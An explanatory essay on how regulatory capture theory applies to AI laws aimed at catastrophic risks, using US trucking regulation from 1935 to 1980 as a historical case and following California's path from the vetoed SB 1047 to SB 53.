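# AI laws aimed at critical risks, and how to keep regulation from being captured by incumbents

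## Critical risks, rent-seeking and regulatory capture

Governments began to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s, and these laws address very different harms. Some address a few very large harms: an AI system helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. Others protect job applicants, borrowers, patients or children from more ordinary harms. A third group reserves certain work for humans.

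All of these laws can also affect firms' profits. If a rule stops one firm from selling a service, the firms that may still sell it face less competition, and firms covered by a rule that nobody enforces escape its burden. Economists and political scientists have studied these effects since the 1960s, mostly in older industries such as trucking and medicine. Their central term is regulatory capture, which means that a special interest steers a law or regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. In AI policy, some critics accuse the largest developers of welcoming safety law because it will burden smaller rivals, while others accuse the same companies of lobbying to keep meaningful requirements out of it.

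### Three kinds of AI law

A critical risk, which statutes usually call a "catastrophic risk", is a risk of very large harm from an AI system, such as many deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Critical-risk laws tend to use two thresholds to decide which companies they cover. The compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, most often 10^26. The revenue threshold is often $500 million a year. A model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at the leading edge. A developer above both thresholds is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

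Sectoral protections, by contrast, govern AI in a given field or use, whatever the size of the possible harm, and bind everyone who operates there. A Connecticut rule that takes effect in January 2027 covers AI companions, which are chatbots built to sustain a relationship with a user. The operator must have a way to detect talk of suicide and must refer the user to crisis services. The rule has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies equally to a start-up with one product and a large laboratory.

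Some laws reserve work for people, for instance by allowing only licensed therapists to treat patients or by requiring a human driver to sit in the truck. Supporters usually defend these laws on safety grounds, but they also protect the incomes of therapists and drivers.

Only four American states, the European Union and South Korea have enacted critical-risk laws. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described the position of the four states in late November 2026.

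- California, SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026; large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- New York, the RAISE Act: takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties of publication.
- Illinois: annual independent audits of compliance, which begin in 2028.
- Connecticut, section 2 of Public Act 26-15: protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, in force since 1 October 2026.
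- European Union, the AI Act: duties for the most capable general-purpose models, applicable since August 2025, inside a much broader law.
- South Korea, the AI Basic Act: safety duties for "high-performance" AI, in force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year.

Congress has not passed a law aimed at critical AI risks, though Tam counts several bipartisan bills that include audits, incident reports and powers to shut systems down.

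Connecticut's rule is the narrowest of the four American rules. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model either giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count.

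The duties that follow concern employees only. A frontier developer may not punish a member of its risk staff who has reasonable cause to report such a danger. By 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. The law firm Davis Polk notes in *Connecticut's AI legislation* that the act requires no public disclosure from developers, whereas California and New York both require a published framework. New York's RAISE Act, however, has no comparable whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The maximum penalty under Connecticut's act is $1,000 per violation. California's maximum is $1 million, according to House (2025) in *AI Legal Watch*.

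South Korea's act combines two of the three kinds in one statute. Its rules on "high-impact" AI are sectoral protections that cover uses such as hiring and loan screening. Its rules on "high-performance" AI are critical-risk duties, under which developers may have to run a risk-management plan and user-protection measures throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Training compute of 10^26 operations is necessary but not sufficient for those duties to apply. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must also meet other criteria, including that it represents the state of the art. When the act came into force, the government believed that no model anywhere met all the criteria, as The Korea Herald reported in *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, which would mean that the world's first national safety duties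 for frontier AI initially applied to no one. During the grace period, officials advise companies and neither investigate nor fine them, and later fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. A pending bill from August 2026 would let the state designate and manage high-risk models directly, according to Ahn's Korean news report *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026).

### Why a small group can beat a large one

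Even in a democracy, small groups often prevail over much larger ones on matters of regulation. Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable law benefits every member of a group, even those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason is stronger in larger groups, because each person's share of the gain is smaller while the time and money needed to take part stay the same.

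Suppose 8,000 people hold a licence to provide some service, and a proposed rule would bar everyone else, including AI systems, from providing it. The rule would raise prices. Each licence holder would gain $5,000, for a total of $40 million, while each of the service's 10 million consumers would lose $6, for a total of $60 million. Of the consumers' loss, $40 million would go to the licence holders. The other $20 million would be a net loss to society, because some people who would have bought the service at the old price would go without it.

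The rule passes anyway, because fighting it isn't worth a consumer's time. An hour spent learning that the bill exists, working out what it does and writing to a legislator costs more than $6, and the outcome would almost certainly be the same if the consumer did nothing. A licence holder with $5,000 at stake has good reason to read the bill. If the holders' association collects $500 from each member, it has $4 million for lobbyists, a tenth of what the members stand to gain. Ten million consumers could match that fund with 40 cents each, but collecting the money would cost at least 40 cents per person.

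Eight thousand licence holders are still a large group by Olson's standard, and some of them will try to free-ride too. Olson argued that organised groups overcome this by offering benefits only to members, such as insurance or a journal, or by making membership compulsory, as some professions do. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that already exists. Consumers of a given service rarely have such an organisation.

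George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a theory of regulation. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good with its own market. Industries and occupations demand it because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out new entrants, hold back substitute products and fix prices, which they cannot do for themselves. Politicians supply it in return for the votes and money they need. According to ProMarket (2021), the publication of the university's Stigler Center, he took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers and so outbid them. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the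 idea famous.

Stigler's most quoted sentence claims too much. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists it first among the article's weaknesses. Industries spend heavily to fight rules on pollution, drug testing and workplace safety, which they would be unlikely to do if they had sought those rules themselves. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, corrected the theory in 1976 with a model of the politician's choices. In his model, political support rises with the industry's profit and falls as consumer prices rise. The politician raises the price as long as the support gained from producers exceeds the support lost among consumers. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut barely reduces it but still wins support from consumers. The politician therefore lets producers have some of the extra profit they want but keeps the price below the monopoly level.

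Peltzman's version fits more of the evidence, since it allows the balance to shift. If the loss in the example were $600 per consumer, or if a newspaper reported the story, the legislator might give the licence holders half of what they asked for, or nothing. His version also allows for rules that do good overall but still favour some firms over others. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, gives two of his examples. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established drug companies can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010, known as Dodd-Frank, aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to leave the business. In both cases the rules impose a fixed compliance cost, meaning one that does not grow with the size of the firm. A reporting duty that costs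 $2 million takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

### The cost of the contest

The $40 million that the licence holders gain is a rent, which in economics means income above what someone could earn in open competition. Older textbooks treated such a transfer as harmless to society as a whole, since one group's loss is another's gain, and counted only the $20 million as waste. Gordon Tullock objected in 1967, comparing these transfers to theft. The stolen money still exists after a burglary, but the burglar's tools and working hours, the locks and the police are real resources that produce nothing except a change in who holds the money. People similarly spend effort to win or keep a rent.

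How much contenders spend depends on how many compete. In a simple model that Tullock published later, each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Together, n equal contenders for a prize V spend V(n − 1)/n. Two rival associations that each want the licence for their own members would therefore spend $20 million between them on the $40 million prize. Ten rivals would spend $36 million, and the total approaches $40 million as the number grows. Society's loss then rises from $20 million towards $60 million. This is an upper figure, because a campaign donation is itself partly a transfer and observed lobbying budgets usually fall far below the rents at stake. Tullock himself asked why the budgets are so small, and economists have not settled the question.

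Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974 and showed that it can waste resources in ways other than lobbying. She studied countries that rationed imports by licence. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built factories they had no use for in order to qualify for more. She estimated that the rents from import licences in Turkey in 1968 were about 15% of national product.

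### Allies and information

Money from concentrated interests is seldom enough to pass a bill, because legislators also need a reason they can give in public. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how a group with moral aims often supplies that reason. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them to reduce drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave legislators a moral case that also served the bootleggers, and the two groups never needed to meet.

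Occupational licensing has the same structure. Conversable Economist acknowledges that licensing doctors and nurses protects patients, but describes how tightly the United States has restricted the supply of doctors. From 1980 to 2025, the population grew by 50% while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.8. Applicants outnumbered places by 2.3 to one in 2025, so a lack of willing students does not explain the low supply.

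The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's scheme to AI. It casts safety advocates, most of them sincere, as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. The developers have a motive to support costly safety rules, because such rules would slow their competitors in a contested market. Five or six companies have traded the lead, about ten more follow close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by around 80% since 2023. The institute proposes private governance through insurers, rating bodies and voluntary standards. Its account of incentives is sound, but it is weak evidence of capture, because it names no statute that a developer obtained in this way, and a company in a contested market has just as good a motive to resist rules that raise its own costs.

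Developers also know more about their systems than any legislature does. R Street points out that officials must rely on the companies' expertise when they write definitions, and that a definition can shift the burden onto somebody else. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different route, which she called information capture and which requires no concealment or bribery. Regulated firms send a regulator so much detailed technical material that only well-funded parties can follow the proceeding, and consumer groups drop out. The agency must answer each point or risk losing in court, and it ends up negotiating with the only party left.

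### Capture by exclusion and capture by weakening

Most of the classic literature concerns rules that were too heavy. In capture by exclusion, an interest group makes rules heavy or restrictive to keep rivals out. The invented licence rule is an example. In capture by weakening, also called corrosive capture, the firms that a rule would bind get it removed, diluted, delayed or left unenforced.

Olson's logic gives a rough forecast of which to expect. A law that reserves work for people concentrates its benefits on the workers concerned and spreads its costs over all their customers, so the danger is exclusion. A critical-risk law instead puts its costs on perhaps a dozen companies, each of which can afford lawyers, while everybody gets a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe, a benefit too small for anyone to notice. Such a law is therefore likely to be weakened. Sectoral protections lie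 between the two, since they burden many businesses of all sizes and help groups, such as borrowers or job applicants, that sometimes have organisations to represent them.

The forecast is only rough, because critical-risk laws can also exclude small entrants. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies will shape any statute written for them, that such statutes entrench incumbents, and that courts should handle AI with the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract. The argument is strongest against rules that impose fixed costs on every firm. It is weaker against a duty that starts at $500 million in revenue, because small rivals do not bear it. However, a high enough threshold also exempts firms that pose the danger, which weakens the law. The figure in the statute does not by itself show whether the threshold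 is protecting small entrants or weakening the law.

### A test for capture

Accusations of capture are cheap. The New Rambler Review, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, credits the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss with noticing that most of them come without any well-specified causal claim. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how to prevent capture, proposed a stricter definition: regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture then has three parts to prove:

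1. a stated public interest that the policy was meant to serve;
2. a shift of the policy away from that interest and towards a special one;
3. action and intent, on the part of the group that gains, to bring the shift about.

Their definition refers to industries, but the same test works for licensed professions and organised workers. Stigler's earlier theory covered both industries and occupations.

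People disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, so that analysts don't substitute their own preferences. This works well for judging an agency that strays from its mandate, but badly when the statute itself is suspect, because a captured legislature can write the special interest into the text. For a new AI law, the better benchmark is the purpose its sponsors declared at the start, together with the early drafts. Comparing later amendments with these shows in which direction the law has moved.

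Carpenter places capture on a spectrum from weak to strong. A weakly captured rule is less effective because of industry influence but still does some good, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule or an entirely different one. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms always buy the regulator and ruin the policy. Repairing a weakly captured safety law is better than repealing it, because repeal would also remove the part that works.

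South Korea's decree shows why the third part is needed. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique written for the privacy association IAPP, argues that the science ministry applied the law to as few entities as possible and declined to add to the list of high-risk uses. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that screens loans with AI it built itself could claim that it provides loans, not AI, and so owes applicants no notice. These limits look like weakening, but companies may not have sought them. The ministry says openly that the law exists mainly to foster the domestic industry, so it may have written a narrow decree without any company asking for it, and loose drafting can leave gaps that nobody intended. Without evidence of what the companies did and meant to achieve, we can conclude that the rule is weak but not that it resulted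 from capture.

Lobbying alone does not prove regulatory capture. Companies lobby on nearly every bill that affects them, often on opposite sides and often without success. Some of what they tell legislators is true and useful, and R Street itself concedes that people inside an industry may share the advocates' worries. Proof would be a link between a company's request and the result, such as an amendment that matches the company's draft and defeats the bill's declared purpose, or internal documents showing that the aim was to exclude rivals.

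Profit from a rule also doesn't prove capture. In the example of the 8,000 licence holders, suppose instead that the unlicensed service was doing real damage, and that the rule now saves each consumer $9 in botched work. Consumers still pay the $6, but come out $3 ahead, or $30 million in total. The licence holders still gain their $40 million and lobbied just as hard. Because the rule serves its stated public interest, it doesn't meet the second part of the test for capture.

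## American trucking, 1935 to 1980: capture that could be measured

Economists can rarely measure capture, because they cannot observe what customers would have paid without the rule. Interstate trucking in the United States is an exception. From 1935 to 1980, a federal agency decided who could carry most goods and at what price. But some farm produce stayed outside the system, truckers bought and sold their licences for cash, and Congress eventually removed most of the controls. Each of these facts gave economists a separate way to estimate the rents.

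### The law and its backers

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had regulated railroads since 1887. By the early 1930s the railroads were losing freight to trucks. Anyone with a truck could enter the business, and during the Great Depression people did so to avoid unemployment, so rates fell as operators competed for customers. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 put interstate trucking under the ICC.

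State regulators, the ICC itself and especially the railroads had lobbied for the law, according to an Econlib encyclopedia entry by Thomas Gale Moore, an economist who advocated deregulation. *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977), by the government economist Milton Kafoglis, adds large trucking firms and large shippers. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the truckers turned to the ICC after a constitutional challenge brought down the industry cartels of the National Recovery Act, which had protected them.

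The public reason for the law was "destructive competition". Supporters argued that operators were neglecting their equipment and driving longer hours. The Federal Bar Association (2015) also records complaints about "wildcatters", who cut rates below their costs and victimised customers. The government's transport coordinator was more candid about who would benefit. According to *Antitrust Issues In The Motor Transportation Industry*, his reports gave three grounds for the law: protecting the railroads, stabilising and consolidating the trucking industry, and supporting organised labour by eliminating drivers who owned their own trucks.

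### How the controls worked

A new trucking company needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the ICC. Companies already operating in 1935 got one automatically if they could document their past service. Everyone else had to show that the public needed the new service, and an objection from an existing carrier usually defeated the application. Moore describes cases in which no existing carrier offered the proposed service, but the ICC still refused the newcomer because a certified carrier now said it would like to provide it.

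Each certificate covered particular goods on particular routes. One company with the right to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo bought a second right, from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. It then had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. Other truckers could carry a product such as tiles to a city but had no authority to carry anything back.

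The ICC also controlled prices. A carrier had to file its rates 30 days before they took effect, and competitors could read them and protest. The ICC normally suspended a protested rate while it investigated, so rivals had a month to try to block a price cut.

Most carriers set their rates through rate bureaus, organisations in which competitors agreed on a common tariff. In most industries this would be illegal price-fixing, but in 1948 Congress exempted the truckers from antitrust law by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut the agreed price or because newcomers do so openly. Public filing of rates exposed secret undercutting, and the certificates kept out most newcomers.

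### When frozen peas became exempt

The 1935 Act exempted trucks carrying unprocessed farm goods from control over entry, routes and rates, but it was unclear how much processing a good could undergo before it lost the exemption. In 1956 the federal courts ruled that frozen fruit and vegetables were exempt, and in 1958 Congress brought them back under control. For about two years, trucks carried these goods on the same roads as before, but without price regulation.

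The US Department of Agriculture's *Interstate Trucking of Frozen Fruits and Vegetables under Agricultural Exemption* (1959), by James Snitzler and Robert Byrne, used data from 107 processors and 55 trucking companies. It compared truck rates in 1955, before the rulings, with rates in 1957, from 166 places of origin to 12 large markets. The average rate fell 19%, from $1.29 to $1.05 per hundred pounds, and rates fell in all 12 markets, by between 11% and 29%. Rail rates on the same routes, which remained regulated, rose by 6% to 14% over roughly the same period, so a general fall in freight prices cannot explain the result.

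Truckers who already held certificates cut their prices too, and 18 of them told the researchers that competition had forced them to. Certificate holders still carried 71% of the frozen produce that went by hired truck between states. Asked about buying trucks if the exemption ended, 14 regulated carriers said they would buy on the assumption that rates would return to a "reasonable", "compensatory" or "normal" level.

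The study has weaknesses. National farm organisations, whose members benefited from the exemption, had asked for the study, and the 1955 rates came from published tariffs while the 1957 rates came from the companies themselves. But other comparisons also suggest that rates were lower without regulation. *Economics of Trucking* (Gerald and Byrne, 1977), an annotated list of USDA research, summarises a similar study of poultry, which the courts had also declared exempt. Exempt rates were lower than the earlier regulated rates in 82% of cases for fresh poultry and 85% for frozen. When USDA returned to the frozen-food processors after 1958, those in the central and eastern states reported mostly higher rates.

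### The price of a certificate

The ICC granted few certificates that allowed real competition, so a company that wanted to enter a market usually had to buy another company's rights. Kafoglis used the price of those rights to measure the rents, since a certificate is only permission to operate and nobody would pay much for it if entry were open.

He gives the example of a trucker who invests $80,000 and would be content with a 10% return, while regulation allows 12%. The trucker earns $9,600 a year, which is $1,600 more than necessary. At a 10% discount rate, an extra $1,600 every year is worth $16,000 today, so that is the value of the certificate.

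The actual prices were high. In 1974 the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, reported that recent buyers had paid about 15% to 20% of the annual revenue that the rights produced. Kafoglis examined 43 sales of operating rights alone between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid $776,800 in total, held the rights for an average of ten years, and received $3,844,100, a gain of 13% a year after inflation. In 1976 one company's rights, recorded in its accounts at $976,000, sold at auction for $20.6 million.

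The ICC replied that it approved more than 80% of applications. Kafoglis thought this figure misleading, because lawyers advised clients not to apply if they meant to compete with an existing carrier, and because many approved certificates were very narrow, such as permission to serve a single new factory. He was also cautious about his own numbers. The sample was small and covered only rights that somebody had chosen to sell, and part of the price reflected the value of joining up awkward routes that regulation had itself created. The best confirmation came after entry became easy, when, Moore reports, the value of operating rights fell close to zero.

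The sale of certificates also changed who had an interest in the system. A trucker who buys the $16,000 certificate in the example earns $9,600 on a total investment of $96,000, an ordinary 10% return, because the original holder took the rent when he sold the certificate. The buyer still has a strong reason to defend the rule, since he would lose $16,000 if the government opened the market.

### Owners and drivers

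The rents went to the owners of trucking companies and their unionised drivers. Moore studied the division in a 1978 article, *The Beneficiaries of Trucking Regulation*. For the owners' gains, a 1976 draft used documents in which buyers of operating rights estimated for the ICC the profit the rights would have brought them in the latest period. Kafoglis reports that the expected return averaged 35% of the price in the ten documents Moore examined, though he thought short-term factors had inflated it. According to Moore's Econlib entry, unionised workers at regulated carriers earned about 50% more than comparable workers in other industries.

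Nancy Rose, another economist, tested both halves of the answer by studying what happened when the controls loosened. In *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (1985), she measured how trucking companies' share prices responded to announcements of deregulation. Investors lowered their estimates of the companies' future profits by an amount equal to 8% to 19% of total firm value. They would have had no reason to do so if drivers had been taking all the rents.

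Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30% more afterwards. She estimated that union drivers across the industry lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Non-union drivers had received no significant share of the rents from regulation.

The wage gap overstates the rent, because union drivers may have been more skilled or had harder jobs. Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, followed the same workers over time and found a much smaller union premium in the 1980s than a comparison between different workers suggests. Rose's result mostly holds despite this objection, because she measured the change in the gap, and deregulation would not by itself have made existing drivers less skilled. Hirsch (1988) also found that union drivers' hourly earnings fell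 after deregulation, while non-union drivers' pay moved with that of similar workers elsewhere.

### Whether it was capture

Defenders of the 1935 Act can reply that the industry's problems were real. In 1953 the US Supreme Court described trucking before the Act as "unstable economically", according to the encyclopedia article *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*. During the Depression many people blamed unregulated markets for the slump, and a member of Congress could sincerely believe that trucking needed order.

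The exempt truckers are a test of whether competition among truckers was always so destructive. Gerald and Byrne list a 1963 survey in which more than three-quarters of exempt carriers had been in business for at least five years, and four in ten for at least fifteen. Another USDA study, in 1969, found no basis for calling competition in the exempt sector "excessive and wasteful". These surveys covered only surviving firms and date from prosperous decades, so they do not show that trucking was stable in 1935, but they are strong evidence against keeping the controls for 45 years.

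Safety is an even weaker defence of controls on entry and prices. The Act gave the ICC separate powers over drivers' qualifications, their hours and the standard of their equipment, and the rules on hours and safety also applied to exempt truckers. The government could therefore regulate safety without deciding who could carry freight or what they could charge. Low rates may have led truckers to skimp on maintenance, but USDA found that exempt carriers of frozen food had newer equipment than regulated ones in 1957, and a later study found no significant difference in the age of tractors. However, a truck's age is only a rough guide to how safely it is driven.

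The controls on trucking entry and rates meet the three-part test for capture, and are a case of capture by exclusion. The stated public interest was stable and safe transport. Policy moved away from that interest when the ICC turned away newcomers who offered services that nobody else provided, and when truckers gained the right to fix prices together. Carriers showed action and intent by using their power to protest against new applicants and lower rates, and their trade association and union later fought to keep the controls. The original Act is a less clear case, because its backers had mixed motives and the railroads, which lobbied hardest, wanted protection from the truckers who later profited. The safety rules do not meet the test.

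### Why the incumbents lost

Evidence alone did not end the system. USDA gave its preliminary figures on frozen food to the commerce committees of both houses in March and April 1958, and Congress ended the exemption that year. Economists had criticised trucking regulation since 1935. President Kennedy asked Congress to reduce it in 1962, and President Ford asked again in 1975, but Ford's bill never passed, according to the trade magazine CCJ.

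Ford then appointed several commissioners to the ICC who favoured competition, which did not require a new law. By the end of 1976 they were publicly supporting it. President Carter appointed more. From 1978 the commission began to loosen its own controls, and the incumbents could no longer preserve the old system by blocking a bill. Moore considers this probably the most significant reason that Congress acted. If Congress did nothing, the ICC would continue to deregulate, so it passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 to confirm some of the commission's changes and limit others.

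The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed deregulation. Compact groups like these usually win, but their opponents this time were better organised than ordinary consumers. Companies that shipped goods by truck had freight bills large enough to make lobbying worthwhile, and they worked with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and liberals such as Senator Edward Kennedy. The shippers wanted cheaper freight and their allies supplied a public reason for it, which shows that a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers can also form in favour of reform.

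The reformers also had far better evidence than critics of regulation usually have. They could point to goods that moved more cheaply without the controls, and to certificates selling for millions of dollars. Much of the research came from within the government. USDA compiled its list of trucking research in 1977 at the Department of Transportation's request. Kafoglis was on the staff of the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which monitored inflation for the White House. Two critics of his study, Kamerschen and Paul (1978), wrote in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking* that it had received "considerable publicity".

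The truckers had warned that small towns would lose service. A 1982 ICC study found that service to small towns and remote areas had improved or stayed the same, though by then the commission had its own policy to defend. Moore reports that rates for full truckloads fell about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982. A recession in the early 1980s probably caused some of that fall. By 1990 the number of licensed carriers had more than doubled, to over 40,000.

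The incumbents saved part of the system. The 1980 Act made certificates much easier to obtain and removed most restrictions on goods and routes. But carriers still had to apply for certificates and file their rates, and they could still agree on increases through rate bureaus. Most states also kept strict controls on trucking within their borders. Within Texas, for example, sending blue jeans from El Paso to Dallas in the years after the Act cost about 40% more than sending them to Dallas from Taiwan.

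## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires AI developers to publish documents and report serious incidents, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model, whereas a trucker in 1950 needed a federal certificate to carry most freight between states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

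The two bills are a good test of critics' accusations against large developers. If large developers use safety law to burden small rivals, the text should put heavy costs on small companies. If they weaken safety law, the drafts should get milder as the industry objects.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in almost the same words as Connecticut's rule. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the same threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both cover expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 also covers a model evading the control of its developer or user.

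The definition counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model helped with ten separate attacks that killed six people each, sixty people would be dead, but none of the attacks would meet the threshold. The definition also excludes most fraud, and biased hiring decisions however many people they affect.

As in Connecticut, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information, so a model does not create such a risk by repeating a chemistry textbook. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

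The law covers models trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large technology company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

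### Duties for all frontier developers, and for large ones

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
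- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- not punish or silence employees who work on these risks and who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects its models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators;
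- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- run an anonymous channel through which its risk staff can report concerns.

None of these duties sets a safety standard. The developer chooses its own tests and limits, and the law holds it to them. A vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one, so the law slightly rewards companies for promising less. Publication works against this incentive because outsiders can compare the frameworks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that a published framework could also help a judge or jury in a later lawsuit decide what counts as reasonable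 care.

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. The penalty doesn't apply to other developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Employees, however, can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

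### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the law's scope.

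Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

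Legislators softened SB 1047 before it reached the governor. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that the bill left an Assembly committee with several amendments that technology companies had urged. Much of the industry still opposed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations that registered against it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders, but the centre supports such laws and gives no evidence of the governor's reasons.

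Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and because it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The first reason fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later, because that bill also uses a compute threshold and reserves most duties for companies with high revenue. The second fits his later actions better, since after the veto he appointed a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on it.

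The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should require them to disclose what they know, and outsiders should check it. The report's cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The experts also argued that disclosure is not enough, because developers can disclose only what they have found. Independent evaluators add more people and more kinds of expertise, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

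### How SB 53 changed in 2025

In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened SB 53. Wiener agreed to add independent audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's analysis compared a developer that checks its own safety work to a student who grades his own exam, and concluded that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification". Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee passed the stronger version despite renewed objections from the industry. By early September, the bill no longer required the audits.

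| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations, and revenue above $100 million | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Limits on release | No release of models that pose unreasonable risk | None | None |
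| Independent audit | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | $10,000 to $10 million, by knowledge and danger | $1 million per violation |
| Who updates the scope | A state board | The Attorney General | The legislature, on advice |

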